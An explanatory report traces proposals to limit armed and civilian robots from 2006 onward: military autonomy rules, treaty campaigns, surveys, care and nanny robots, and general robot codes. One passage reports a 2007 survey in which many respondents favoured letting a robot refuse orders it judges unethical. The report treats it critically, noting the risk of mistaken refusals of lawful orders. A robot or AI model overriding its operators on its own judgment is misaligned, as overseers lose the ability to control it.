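The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* described how unmanned aircraft might develop between 2009 and 2047. Michael Donley, the civilian head of the Air Force, and Norton Schwartz, its top general, approved it on 23 June 2009, according to the Air Force's *Air Force leaders roll out UAS flight plan* (2009).

Under the plan, nobody could authorise a machine to make lethal decisions until political and military leaders had resolved the legal and ethical questions, including whether machines should have this ability, when commanders should use it, who would be responsible for mistakes, and what limits to place on the machines. The planners wanted leaders to discuss these questions soon, so that policy would guide the technology.

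If leaders allowed some autonomy, commanders would decide how much to permit for each type of mission, as they already did with rules of engagement. Humans would be "on the loop," supervising the robots and able to override them instantly.

It was sensible to ask these questions before the aircraft existed, but the planners set no deadline for answering them and no standard for judging the answers. They also noted that a nuclear strike by unmanned aircraft might become technically feasible before anyone had developed the safeguards. The military leaders who wanted the aircraft would help decide whether they had met their own condition.

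The override is weaker than it sounds. The planners expected that by 2047 technology could cut the cycle of observing, deciding and acting to microseconds or nanoseconds. A person takes about a fifth of a second (200,000 microseconds) to react. As with the Korean sentry gun, a veto would probably come too late for the first victims. An override also needs a working communications link, which the planners conceded nobody can fully guarantee.

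The plan lasted less than five years. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* (2014) replaced it in February 2014.

### Let machines target machines

John Canning was a chief engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center, a US Navy laboratory. He wanted the military to be able to use large numbers of armed robots, and thought that an operator for each one would cost too much. In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a presentation from about 2006, he complained that the existing rules effectively "welded" an operator to every armed machine.

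He proposed that a robot could find and destroy enemy weapons on its own, but that a human operator would have to take control to kill a person. A setting he called "Dial-a-Level" would switch the robot between these two modes. Before destroying a weapon, the robot would warn the person using it, and it might use non-lethal force to make him abandon it. If he kept using the weapon instead of dropping it, he would be killed when the robot destroyed it.

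Canning pointed out that the US already had weapons like this. One version of the Tomahawk missile searched for enemy ships after reaching its target area. The CAPTOR mine listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at them, and the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile could shoot down incoming missiles automatically. In his terms, these weapons attacked the bow or the arrow but not the archer, although people might still die as a result. He saw the same distinction in the debate about landmines, where anti-tank mines caused much less controversy than mines that target people.

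These precedents offer limited reassurance, because weapons that target machines, as Canning's rule allows, can still kill the people inside them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three men on board.

The rule is even harder to apply on land, where people carry their weapons and destroying a rifle usually means shooting whoever is holding it. Canning quoted a US military lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that in many situations soldiers could target the gun, the person holding it or both, and "legally there's no difference". This supports Canning's argument that the gun can be a lawful target, but it also means the rule gives the person holding the gun little extra protection if the robot uses a lethal weapon.

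Sharkey objected in 2008 that a robot couldn't single out a weapon without singling out the person using it. He imagined a robot shooting a little girl who had pointed her ice cream at it because she wanted to share. Even a robot that recognised rifles perfectly would still have to determine whether the person carrying one was an enemy, a farmer or a policeman.

Canning may also have allowed an exception to his rule. He expected the robots to draw fire and wanted them to "kill the source", since the attacker would already have shown hostile intent, but "the source" could mean the gun or the person firing it. The rule makes the most sense for missiles in flight, which have nobody on board.

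### Have a human approve every attack

A stricter rule would keep a human in the loop for every attack, including attacks on machines. Canning said this was already required for armed unmanned systems, though his examples show that the US made exceptions. The rule would permit a robot that acts as an extension of a soldier but forbid one that decides for itself when to fire.

The main attraction of requiring human approval, as Sparrow accepted, is that it would avoid the responsibility gap. It might also limit the harm from software errors. A thousand robots running the same program may all make the same mistake on the same day, but they could act on it only if a thousand separate approvals failed to catch it. An operator may also know something the robot doesn't, such as that a group of armed men are guests at a wedding.

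Canning's complaint about cost is fair, since fifty robots might need fifty operators. But if the operators prevent wrongful deaths, saving their wages is a weak reason to remove them.

Missile defence is a more serious problem for the rule. A missile travelling at five times the speed of sound covers about a mile every second, so if a Patriot's radar first detects it 50 miles away, the crew has less than a minute to respond. Crews using the Phalanx gun have even less time because it fires at much closer range. A strict version of the rule would forbid the automatic modes that protect these crews, even when the target is a missile with nobody inside.

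Supporters could make an exception for incoming missiles. They would then have to decide whether it also covers artillery shells, aircraft, and the people who launch the missiles. Each extension would bring the rule closer to Canning's.

### Ban autonomous weapons by treaty

In *The Guardian* in August 2007, Sharkey called for international legislation. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Asaro, Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who worked on arms control. In their founding statement, they called for an international discussion of several limits. One was a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, on the grounds that machines should not decide to kill people.

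The founders also proposed limits on the range and weapons of robots that humans control remotely, and a ban on arming any unmanned system with nuclear weapons. They wanted to keep robot weapons out of space too.

At the committee's workshop in Berlin in September 2010, most participants supported a statement calling for arms control. They declared it unacceptable for machines to decide on the use of force, and wanted at least one person to be legally accountable for every such decision. They argued that armed robots were speeding up war and making it harder for people to decide responsibly. They also argued that an uncrewed aircraft has no more right to cross a border than a crewed one.

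A treaty of this kind would go further than requiring human approval, which restricts only how an army uses its robots. The army could still build and store robots capable of fighting without approval, and later drop the requirement. The committee wanted to stop governments from developing such robots, which would also deal with the arms race that Sparrow expected.

The committee's arguments support bans of different lengths. If robots are banned because they can't tell civilians from combatants, governments could lift the ban once robots can. But if a machine should never decide to kill a person, the ban has to be permanent. Asaro later developed the second argument by comparing killing in war to a criminal trial, in which a human has to consider the case.

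A permanent ban could lead to more civilian deaths if robots eventually proved better than soldiers at avoiding them. Arkin later said he would prefer a moratorium to a ban for this reason. Supporters of a permanent ban have to accept that risk or argue that robots will never be better than soldiers at sparing civilians, and in 2010 nobody had the evidence to show whether they would be.

It would also be hard to check whether countries were obeying. Inspectors can count missiles or tanks, but a drone that needs permission to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't. The difference could be a few lines of software (with Canning's "Dial-a-Level", it would be a single setting), and the owner could change it once the inspectors had left.

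A treaty can be useful even if nobody can enforce it perfectly. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people, before these were in common use, and in 1997 many countries signed a treaty against anti-personnel mines, although the United States, Russia and China did not. But a robot that can react faster than its enemy offers a bigger advantage than either weapon did, so governments would probably be more tempted to cheat.

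Lin and colleagues' objection that a country would handicap itself applies if its rivals refuse to join a treaty, but not if they join and obey it.

### Nine deaths in South Africa

The malfunction of a South African anti-aircraft gun in October 2007 shows how these proposals might have worked in practice. The gun went out of control during an army exercise, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, called it a semi-autonomous robotic cannon and cited the accident as evidence that military robots could fail on the battlefield.

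They relied on early press reports. The gun had two 35-millimetre barrels and a computerised aiming system. An army spokesman said at first that it appeared to have jammed before it opened fire, and newspapers reported that an officer had tried to switch it off and failed. The army's inquiry reportedly blamed a mechanical fault. If so, the shooting did not result from a decision by the gun's computer, and restrictions on what machines may decide would not have addressed the cause.

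| Proposal | Would it have allowed the gun? | Would it have prevented the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Test and introduce gradually | Yes, after testing | Perhaps, but armies had used guns of this type for years |
| Settle the ethics first | Yes, unless the gun chose its own targets | Only with an override that worked |
| Machines target machines | Yes, because its targets are aircraft | No |
| Human approval for every attack | Yes, if it fired only on command | Only if a reliable lock kept it from firing without a command |
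| Treaty ban | Probably, if a soldier normally chose the targets | Only if the treaty also covered semi-autonomous guns |

It would be harsh to judge a treaty by this accident, since the committee was worried about machines that select their own victims. The accident counts more against Canning's rule, because a weapon designed to attack machines killed nine people. A mechanical stop that kept the barrels from swinging towards the other soldiers might have done more good than any of the five proposals.

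### What people thought in 2007

Moshkina and Arkin ran an online survey to find out whether robotics researchers, soldiers, policymakers and the public would accept lethal robots. They advertised it in robotics newsletters, at conferences and in internet discussion groups, and articles in The Economist and Der Spiegel also mentioned it. They emailed 268 state politicians in Georgia and Oregon, but only 13 replied. In all, 517 people responded and 430 gave usable answers.

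The respondents were not a representative sample, because they had all chosen to take part and 54% of those with usable answers had experience of robotics research. Moshkina and Arkin counted only 116 as the general public, meaning people with no experience of robotics, policymaking or the military. Of the 87 people who didn't finish, 43% gave up when they reached the questions about when to use soldiers and robots, so the results may leave out people who found the subject disturbing. Moshkina and Arkin acknowledged these problems and did a statistical analysis only for the roboticists.

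They compared a human soldier, a robot acting as an extension of a soldier, and an autonomous robot. The table gives the percentage who agreed that using each was acceptable.

| Use | Human soldier | Robot under a soldier's control | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six military roles | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| Reconnaissance | 91% | 93% | 85% |
| Crowd control | 78% | 54% | 30% |
| Average of situations in which they might take a life | 68% | 56% | 33% |
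| Covert operations at home | 58% | 46% | 22% |

The less control a human had over a robot, the less willing people were to accept it, but the robot's job mattered at least as much. Most accepted using an autonomous robot to scout ahead of an army, but far fewer accepted using one to control a crowd, where it might use force against civilians.

The 51% figure probably overstates support for any real robot, because Moshkina and Arkin told people to assume that the autonomous robot would follow the same rules of engagement as a soldier. Even on that assumption, only 43% of the general public accepted it, compared with 62% of people with policymaking experience.

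The survey also covered who was to blame for a lethal mistake. These are the percentages who held each party "significantly" or "very significantly" responsible:

| Party | Mistake by a soldier | Mistake by a robot under a soldier's control | Mistake by an autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The soldier | 86% | 89% | Not asked |
| Senior military authorities | 71% | 68% | 77% |
| Politicians | 44% | 48% | 58% |
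| The robot's designer | Not asked | 40% | 71% |
| The robot | Not asked | 18% | 41% |

Sparrow had argued that nobody could fairly be blamed for what an autonomous robot did. Most of these people blamed both the military authorities and the designer. This suggests that a rule making commanders responsible would seem natural to many people, though it doesn't refute Sparrow, since people often blame others unfairly. More surprisingly, 41% blamed the robot.

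Support for letting a robot refuse an unethical order ranged from 49% of people with policymaking experience to about two-thirds of the general public. A quarter of all respondents opposed it. Moshkina and Arkin took the overall majority in favour to mean that people thought it more important for a robot to behave ethically than to stay under human control. But respondents knew from the question that the order was unethical. They might have answered differently about a robot that sometimes refuses a lawful order by mistake, a risk that Lin and colleagues listed.

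About 69% of the people Arkin surveyed thought that using robots would make wars easier to start, and only 5% thought it would make them harder. While 79% saw saving soldiers' lives as a significant benefit, only 53% said the same about saving civilians. Arkin hoped robots would make civilians safer, but many respondents seem to have expected the opposite, and 67% were concerned that robots would put civilians at risk.

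### Later polls

Later polls mostly found more people against autonomous weapons than for them, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Corpuz-Bosshart (2015), in *Most people want fully autonomous weapons banned*, reported on a survey by the Open Roboethics initiative, a research group at the University of British Columbia. Of the respondents, 67% wanted an international ban and more than 80% opposed using such weapons for aggression. Just over a thousand people from 54 countries took part, about 20 per country on average, so the survey can't show what people in any particular country thought.

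The polling company Ipsos used much larger samples. Its *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) covered 20,505 adults in 28 countries, of whom 61% opposed using these weapons and 21% supported it. Opposition was also 61% in late 2018, when Ipsos polled 26 countries, up from 56% in January 2017. In the 2018 poll, support was highest in India, at 50%, and Israel, at 41%. In South Korea, where Samsung had developed its sentry gun, 74% were opposed.

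The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the Ipsos polls. Human Rights Watch, a founding member of the campaign, used the usual definition of an autonomous weapon in *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (2021). But Moshkina and Arkin asked people to assume that the robot followed a soldier's rules, and more than half of their respondents were roboticists. These differences could explain much of the gap between the 51% who accepted an autonomous robot in 2007 and the 21% who supported autonomous weapons in 2021, so the figures are not good evidence that the public changed its mind.

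Americans seem more willing to accept these weapons if a rival might get them first. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) described a Gallup poll in which 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but opinions shifted when the question supposed that another country was working on them. This would make it hard for a government to keep a ban that its rivals had rejected. However, "AI-enabled weapons" is a much broader term than "autonomous weapons" and can include software that only helps a soldier aim.

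The results of a February 2026 poll were closer to the older argument about keeping a human in the loop. ITIF, a technology think tank, surveyed a representative sample of 1,976 American adults for *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). It found that 79% wanted a human to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 49% supported researching AI-controlled weapons but not deploying them. The latter group would probably prefer a requirement for human approval to the committee's ban, which would also have stopped development.

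The poll took place during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let its model be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A month later, another group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported in *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* that three-quarters of the public supported limits on both. But its *AI Military Use Survey* (2026) combined surveillance and weapons in a single question, so someone who cared only about surveillance might well have said yes to both.

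## What limits were proposed for cars, surgery and care at home?

The proposals for civilian machines were much milder than those for armed robots. The Royal Academy of Engineering wanted the government and the public to discuss driverless cars, surgical robots and smart homes before they became common, but it didn't want to forbid any of them. Critics of robots that look after people proposed the strictest limits. They objected to machines that only appear to care. Other groups wrote or promised general codes for robots, but none were binding.

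### The Academy's roundtable

Fifteen people took part in the roundtable, and Natasha McCarthy wrote up the discussion in 15 pages. The participants included Ginny Clarke of the Highways Agency, which ran England's motorways, Peter Gore of Newcastle University's Institute of Ageing and Health, and engineers from BAE Systems and IBM. Blay Whitby of the University of Sussex gave one of the presentations, and Noel Sharkey also contributed. The Academy's main recommendation was to consult the public, but nobody on its list of participants represented drivers, patients or older people.

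The Academy expected cars to become driverless in stages. Early systems would warn the driver, and later ones would respond to some warnings themselves or park the car. Cars and highway operators would then exchange information to prevent collisions. In the final stage, a central system would manage every vehicle's speed, distance and route.

This last stage raised a problem of fairness. Replacing the country's cars takes up to ten years, so old and new cars would have to share the road, and a centrally managed highway might shut out the old ones. This stage would also be hard to organise. Automatic trains are easiest to introduce on a metro with one operator, and harder on Britain's railways, where one company owns the track and others run the trains. The Academy thought roads, where individuals own the cars, would be harder still.

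The government had chosen to let the market lead. The Academy wanted it to consider regulation early, because cars might become driverless gradually, without a tipping point. Drivers had already handed over some control to engine management systems, and many let satellite navigation choose their route. This is a good argument, since a gradual change may never give Parliament an obvious moment to act.

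The Academy's interest in centrally managed highways was less useful, because the cars in DARPA's 2007 race had driven without a central system. The main question for such cars is whether they drive well enough.

### Should a person always be able to take over?

The Academy asked whether anyone should design a system that a human operator can't shut down. All technologies fail, which is a reason to keep an override. But people sometimes panic in an emergency, and operators don't always have good intentions, so an override could do harm.

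A mid-air collision over southern Germany in 2002 supports this worry. An automatic warning system told the crew of a Russian airliner to climb, but an air traffic controller told them to descend. They obeyed the controller and hit a cargo plane that was descending on its own warning system's instructions. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, illustrate the opposite danger. Software acting on faulty sensor readings repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down, and the crews couldn't regain control.

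Whether an override helps depends partly on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a supervisor corrects 80% of a machine's mistakes but panics and overrules 2% of its correct decisions. The table applies these invented figures to 10,000 emergencies.

| | Machine wrong 10% of the time | Machine wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes without an override | 1,000 | 100 |
| Machine's mistakes that the supervisor misses | 200 | 20 |
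| Correct decisions that the supervisor overrules | 180 | 198 |
| Mistakes with an override | 380 | 218 |

The override prevents most of the worse machine's mistakes but more than doubles the better machine's. If all mistakes are equally harmful, the override is worthwhile only if the machine is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. But nobody knows a new machine's error rate in real emergencies, so it makes sense to start with an override and remove it only if the records show that it does more harm than good.

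An override that switches off a lathe usually makes it safe, but one that switches off a car at 70 miles per hour or a surgical robot in the middle of a cut doesn't. These machines need a way to stop safely by themselves or a person who is ready to take over. *Keeping the On/Off Switch*, a response to the Academy on a bioethics website, asked whether an off switch would make an autonomous system pointless. It wouldn't, because a robot vacuum cleaner with an off switch can still find its own way around a room.

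### How safe is safe enough?

The Academy also asked whether autonomous systems should have to meet higher standards than systems with human operators, and if so, how much higher. It didn't give a figure, but it complained that people compare these systems with perfection instead of with what they would replace. It thought delaying a machine that fails less often than people do would be counterproductive.

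Just over 2,200 people died on Britain's roads in 2009. If driverless cars could have prevented a tenth of these deaths, delaying them for a year to try to perfect them would have led to about 220 avoidable deaths.

A machine that is safer on average can still harm people whom a human would not have harmed. Chris Elliott, who presented at the roundtable, told Digital Health that if a robot surgeon was better than a human one, most patients would be better off with it, but that it might occasionally do something no human would be "so stupid as to do".

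Suppose surgeons lose 10 of every 1,000 patients and a robot loses 5, but 3 of those 5 would have survived with a surgeon. The robot saves 8 patients the surgeons would have lost and loses 3 they would have saved. A patient who doesn't know which group she will be in should choose the robot, but the families of those 3 could truthfully say that a surgeon would have saved their relative.

According to Experientia's *Are we ready for the Autonomous Age?*, which relays a New Scientist report, another participant, Will Stewart, expected a "yuk factor" when an autonomous surgeon made a mistake, with people finding the error revolting in a way that human failings are not. That reaction is a poor reason to accept five more deaths in every 1,000 operations.

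Consent is a better reason for a higher standard. The Academy noted that people accept a risk more readily if they feel they can control it. A patient can usually refuse a robot surgeon, but a pedestrian can't choose which cars are on the road. This suggests a stricter standard for driverless cars than for surgical robots, even if both are safer than the people they replace.

The Academy also wanted a formal process for certifying that autonomous systems met the standard, partly because the systems might be difficult to insure without one. It didn't say who should run the process. Certification is harder for machines that learn, because they may behave differently months after passing a test. The Academy hoped that work under way on unmanned aircraft would offer some lessons for cars.

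### Homes that watch their occupants

The Academy worried more about smart homes than about cars, because the technology was closer to use and there had been very little debate about it. A smart home could learn an older person's habits, raise the alarm if she fell or didn't get out of bed, and order food when the fridge was empty. Robots were already entertaining children in Japanese shopping centres while their parents shopped, and the NHS's advisory body had approved an online counselling programme called Beat the Blues.

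The Academy thought these systems could help people stay in their own homes, but might leave them lonely if relatives and health workers visited less often. It warned that "tricks" could make a machine seem to have emotions. Vulnerable people might believe they were talking to another person, especially if the machine used a recording of a familiar voice.

Nobody had discussed how companies and doctors should use the data, either. The Academy asked whether the person being monitored, her doctor or the company running the system should decide. A fall alarm has to alert someone else to be useful, so she can't keep all the data to herself, but she could still have a say in whether the company may sell a record of what she eats.

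Consent was harder still, because people with dementia might not understand what a system does, and a patient might not feel able to refuse if a doctor asked her to try it. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 already provided a test for consent, based on whether a person can understand the relevant information, remember it, weigh it up and communicate a decision. But the test applies to a particular decision at a particular time, and sensors that a woman agrees to at 75 might still be recording her at 80, when she has dementia.

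The Academy insisted most firmly that nobody should leave ethical issues for programmers to decide, "either implicitly or explicitly". A programmer who chooses how long a person can stay in bed before an alarm goes off is making a decision about that person's privacy, perhaps without realising it.

But the Academy also warned against too much caution. It didn't want governments to apply the precautionary principle "too liberally" by halting any research that might cause concern, or to let public opinion alone decide which research to fund. It pointed out that people had once objected to heart transplants, and had opposed railways because trains killed people.

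Railways did flourish despite the objections, but under strict safety laws. After a crash near Armagh killed about 80 people in 1889, Parliament required passenger trains to have automatic brakes and made safer signalling compulsory. The example is therefore a good argument against a ban, but not against regulation.

### Robots for older people

Sparrow and Sparrow (2006), in *In the hands of machines?*, were far more hostile to robots in care. Robert Sparrow, who later argued against killer robots, wrote the paper with Linda Sparrow, an aged-care consultant. They examined the use of robots as servants, cleaners, monitors and companions, and had two main objections.

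The Sparrows' practical objection was that robots would replace human contact. Older Australians who lived alone spent about 79% of their waking time by themselves, and some frail people's only regular visitors were those who washed them or cleaned their rooms. Staff accounted for 75–80% of the operating costs of high-care homes. The Sparrows expected managers to use robots to cut staff, whatever the designers intended.

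Sparrow and Sparrow also questioned whether technology restores an older person's independence. When an older woman tells a cleaner where to put a chair, she exercises some control over her life, and another person takes her wishes seriously. A robot might put the chair in the same place, but they thought she was unlikely to get the same recognition from it.

Prescott, in *The Risks and Benefits of using Robots in Care*, replied that this was a slippery-slope argument and that the Sparrows hadn't shown how likely the bad outcome was. He wanted critics to consider what might prevent it as well as what might cause it. A law setting minimum staff numbers might prevent it, for example. The Sparrows also weakened their case by doubting that robots would be cheaper than care workers, who earn very little. If robots aren't cheaper, managers have little reason to replace care workers with them.

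Their moral objection was to deception. They argued that a robot can't care about anyone, because it doesn't share human frailties or understand what makes tears appropriate. If an older person feels loved by a robot, she is usually mistaken. People want to have friends, not just to believe they do, so the mistake harms her even if she is happier. Anyone who gives her the robot to make her believe it loves her is manipulating her.

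The argument is strongest when the user thinks the robot loves her, and weaker if she knows it is a machine and enjoys its company anyway. Sparrow and Sparrow accepted that this could happen, but compared it to an interesting view from a window and doubted that the benefit would last, which researchers could test.

They thought a robot that helped staff turn people in bed or carry meal trays could improve care, as long as the home kept the same number of staff. Monitoring by robot might also be better than frequent visits that the person found intrusive.

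The Sparrows proposed deciding which robots to allow through a deliberative poll, in which a representative group of older people would question experts, discuss the issue at length and then vote. Voters should be able to choose more expensive human care, or less time with a human carer, rather than only a robot or no carer. The Sparrows thought such a poll was highly unlikely to support most of the proposed uses.

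A poll's results could also conflict with the Sparrows' moral argument. Well-informed people might agree to a robot companion if they later developed dementia, knowing that they would then mistake it for a friend. The Sparrows would have to overrule them or accept that people can consent in advance to some deception.

In a later paper, *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow conceded that robots might become more capable than pessimists expect. That would answer the objection that robots can't do the work, but critics could still object that they might leave people with less human company.

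### Robots for children

Noel Sharkey and Amanda Sharkey, colleagues at Sheffield, made a related argument about children in *The crying shame of robot nannies*. Companies in Japan and South Korea were already selling or developing robots that could recognise a child's face, hold a simple conversation and send pictures to a parent's phone. The Sharkeys feared that parents would eventually leave small children with such machines for most of the day.

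Two studies gave some evidence that children treat robots as more than toys. In one, preschool children played with Sony's robot dog AIBO and a stuffed dog. The children said similar things about the two, but researchers recorded them mistreating the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot only 39 times. In the other, a small humanoid robot spent five months in a day-care centre, where toddlers hugged it and came to treat it rather like another child.

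The Sharkeys argued that a robot couldn't return this attachment properly. A carer needs to recognise that a child is crying and work out why, since a lost toy and abuse call for different responses. Young children whose carers repeatedly misread them can develop insecure attachments, which may affect how they relate to other people. The Sharkeys also cited 1950s experiments in which baby monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy for comfort but grew up with severe social problems.

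None of this evidence comes from children raised by robots, and running that experiment would be unethical. The monkeys had no living mother, so we can infer little from them about a child who spends an hour a day with a robot and the rest with her family. Sharkey and Sharkey accepted that occasional use might be no worse than a few hours of television.

The Sharkeys were also less strict about deception than the Sparrows. A puppet show fools small children without hurting them. The Sharkeys thought the illusion became harmful when it drew a child into a false relationship or made parents overestimate the robot.

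A robot might also make neglect harder to prove. The Sharkeys described an English case in which parents left their 16-month-old child alone at home about three times, for up to three hours, while they went to work. Both received two-year prison sentences, although the child had suffered no physical harm. The Sharkeys thought negligence would have been difficult to prove if a robot had been watching the child and the parents could have got home within a couple of minutes. Emotional harm would be even harder to prove, because children can have emotional problems for many other reasons.

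They also worried about robots that restrain children. Almost everyone would want a robot to stop a child from running into traffic. But the same ability would let a robot take away her doughnuts to keep her from getting fat, and somebody would have to decide when a robot should be allowed to intervene.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher at the University of Bath, agreed in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage* that no robot could replace a parent, but she thought the Sharkeys exaggerated the danger. She expected manufacturers to undersell their robots as toys or monitors, with warnings about supervision, because they wouldn't want liability for harming children. Most parents, she thought, would use the robots much as they use television. She did worry that some children might prefer robots because they are more predictable than people, and so bond less with their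 parents and friends.

Petters, Waters and Schonbrot (2010), in *Strange carers*, argued that children with part-time robot carers would probably still form their main attachments to people. This is a good reply about part-time care, but it doesn't cover the nearly exclusive care the Sharkeys feared most.

Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) replied in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* that they had deliberately examined the extreme case, as an engineer tests a system until it breaks and then works backwards. They accepted that Bryson's route into the home was more likely than false advertising. Whitby, who had spoken at the Academy's roundtable, suggested that it might happen gradually, with parents setting strict limits on the robot's use at first, then relaxing them as their working hours grew longer.

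The Sharkeys wanted codes of practice, and perhaps laws, to require honest advertising and warnings about overuse. If Whitby was right, the warnings would do little good, because parents would already know they were leaving the child for too long. The measures would help parents who misunderstood the robot more than those who had no other childcare.

### Codes for robots in general

Several groups tried to write rules for all robots, or at least to prepare for such rules. They included EURON (a European network of robotics researchers), the governments of South Korea and Japan, the American researchers Robin Murphy and David Woods, and a British research council.

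| Code | Whom it addressed | Whether it bound anyone |
|---|---|---|
| EURON roadmap, 2006 | Designers, manufacturers and users | No, it listed problems for discussion |
| South Korea's charter, announced in 2007 | Manufacturers and users | No, it was only a plan |
| Japan's safety guidelines, 2007 | Mainly manufacturers | No, they were advice |
| Murphy and Woods's three laws, 2009 | People who design and deploy robots | No, they were a proposal in a journal |
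| UK principles, drafted in 2010 | Designers, builders and users | No, they had no legal force |

The *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (Veruggio, 2006) came out of a workshop in Genoa and drew on more than 50 contributors. Veruggio said it could not be a declaration of principles because nobody had authorised the group to write one. It looked about ten years ahead and considered the ethics of people who make and use robots, leaving aside whether robots might one day have moral duties or rights of their own.

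Gianmarco Veruggio, the Italian roboticist who coordinated the project, took much the same view of precaution as the Academy. In a separate paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, he endorsed taking precautions before science has fully established a danger, but didn't want this to cause "paralysis". Neither he nor the Academy said how to tell a reasonable delay from paralysis.

Poole noted in *Robots After Roomba* that South Korea's government aimed to put a robot in every home by 2013, which gave it a practical reason to want rules. According to press reports in 2007, the country's planned charter would keep robots under human control, protect the data they collected, and prevent people and robots from abusing each other. Veruggio, in *Model behaviour*, welcomed the plan but thought it would take a while, because a charter should answer questions and researchers were still working out what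 the questions were. Sharkey and Sharkey wrote that no code had yet appeared from South Korea, Japan or EURON.

They seem to have missed the safety guidelines that Japan's trade ministry issued in 2007. The ministry asked manufacturers of robots that work near people to assess and reduce the risks. Press reports of an earlier draft mentioned softer materials, enough sensors to avoid collisions, and emergency shut-off buttons. Requiring a shut-off button makes sense for a slow household robot, which can usually stop without endangering anyone, but it would not settle the Academy's question about a car at speed.

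Murphy and Woods started from Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect people from harm, obey them unless this would cause harm, and protect itself if this doesn't conflict with the other two. In their article "Beyond Asimov", they argued that responsibility belongs with people, and rewrote the laws roughly as follows:

1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
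2. A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly and doesn't break the first two laws.

Under the second law, a robot shouldn't obey everyone. A hospital robot, for instance, should take instructions about medicine from a nurse but not from a visitor. The third law improves on a simple off switch because it requires designers to plan how a person will take over. But the phrase "highest standards" in the first law doesn't specify how safe a robot must be, and the law gives little guidance to the owner of a new machine if professional standards for it don't yet exist.

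In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of Britain's robotics research, helped bring together experts who drafted five principles. Bryson and Whitby were among them. The principles say that:

- nobody should design robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security
- humans are responsible for robots, and should design and operate them to comply with existing law, including privacy law, as far as practicable
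- robots are products, so their makers should ensure that they are safe and secure
- designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make it clear that a robot is a machine
- it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot

The exception for national security would let a government build most of the weapons that Sharkey's committee wanted to ban. The principle on deception is closer to what the critics of robot care had asked for, but it allows more than the Sparrows would. The drafters accepted that a robot pet might give pleasure by appearing to have feelings, provided its owner could find out how the illusion worked. This rule is reasonable for most adults, but an owner with dementia might be told the truth and soon forget it.

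## How did the debate on armed robots lead to military rules and treaty talks?

Between 2010 and 2013, human rights lawyers and campaign groups turned the academics' arguments about armed robots into demands on governments. The US Defense Department issued rules for its own autonomous weapons in 2012, and governments began discussing international rules in Geneva in 2014. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to develop an agreement, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

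### How campaigners came to the issue

Philip Alston, the lawyer who doubted that anyone could reduce the laws of war to formulae, was also the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, an independent expert on unlawful killings. In 2010 he told the General Assembly that the UN and human rights groups had given too little attention to robotic weapons. He wanted the Secretary-General to bring experts together to discuss how such weapons could comply with the law, and whether anyone should ever fully automate lethal force.

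The large campaign groups took another two years to act. The political scientist Charli Carpenter studied such delays in her 2014 book *"Lost" Causes*, partly through focus groups with people who work on human security. She found that a cause usually needs the backing of a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch or the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), because smaller groups follow their lead. Sharkey's committee was made up of academics with few of these connections. Killer robots also sounded like science fiction, and there were no survivors to introduce to diplomats, as campaigners had done with landmines.

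Jody Williams, who had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the campaign against landmines, helped change this. Her husband, Steve Goose, ran the arms division of Human Rights Watch. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a preemptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013, with Sharkey's committee among its founders.

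Carpenter's explanation fits the timing, since the robots changed little between 2009 and 2012. But American drone strikes were attracting much more criticism by then, and it's hard to separate the two influences.

Most of the campaigners' arguments had been made before. Like Sharkey, Human Rights Watch doubted in *Losing Humanity* that Arkin's ethical governor could apply the laws of war. It also agreed with Sparrow that there might be no fair way to hold anyone responsible for a robot's unlawful acts.

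Christof Heyns, who succeeded Alston at the UN, was more cautious. In 2013 he asked every country to stop testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots until governments agreed on international rules. He accepted that robots might save lives in some ways, as Arkin hoped, but doubted that a machine should ever have the power to kill people. A moratorium suited both sides for a while, because Arkin could use the time to find out whether robots would behave better than soldiers, and supporters of a permanent ban could use it to negotiate one. In May 2014, Arkin and Sharkey debated the question in front of diplomats at the first expert meeting in Geneva.

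### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the directive aimed to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", or attacks nobody meant to make. Possible causes of such failures included human error, faulty software and hacking.

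The directive's best-known rule is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate". In 2018 the US government told other countries that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that a person can exercise judgment without controlling the weapon by hand.

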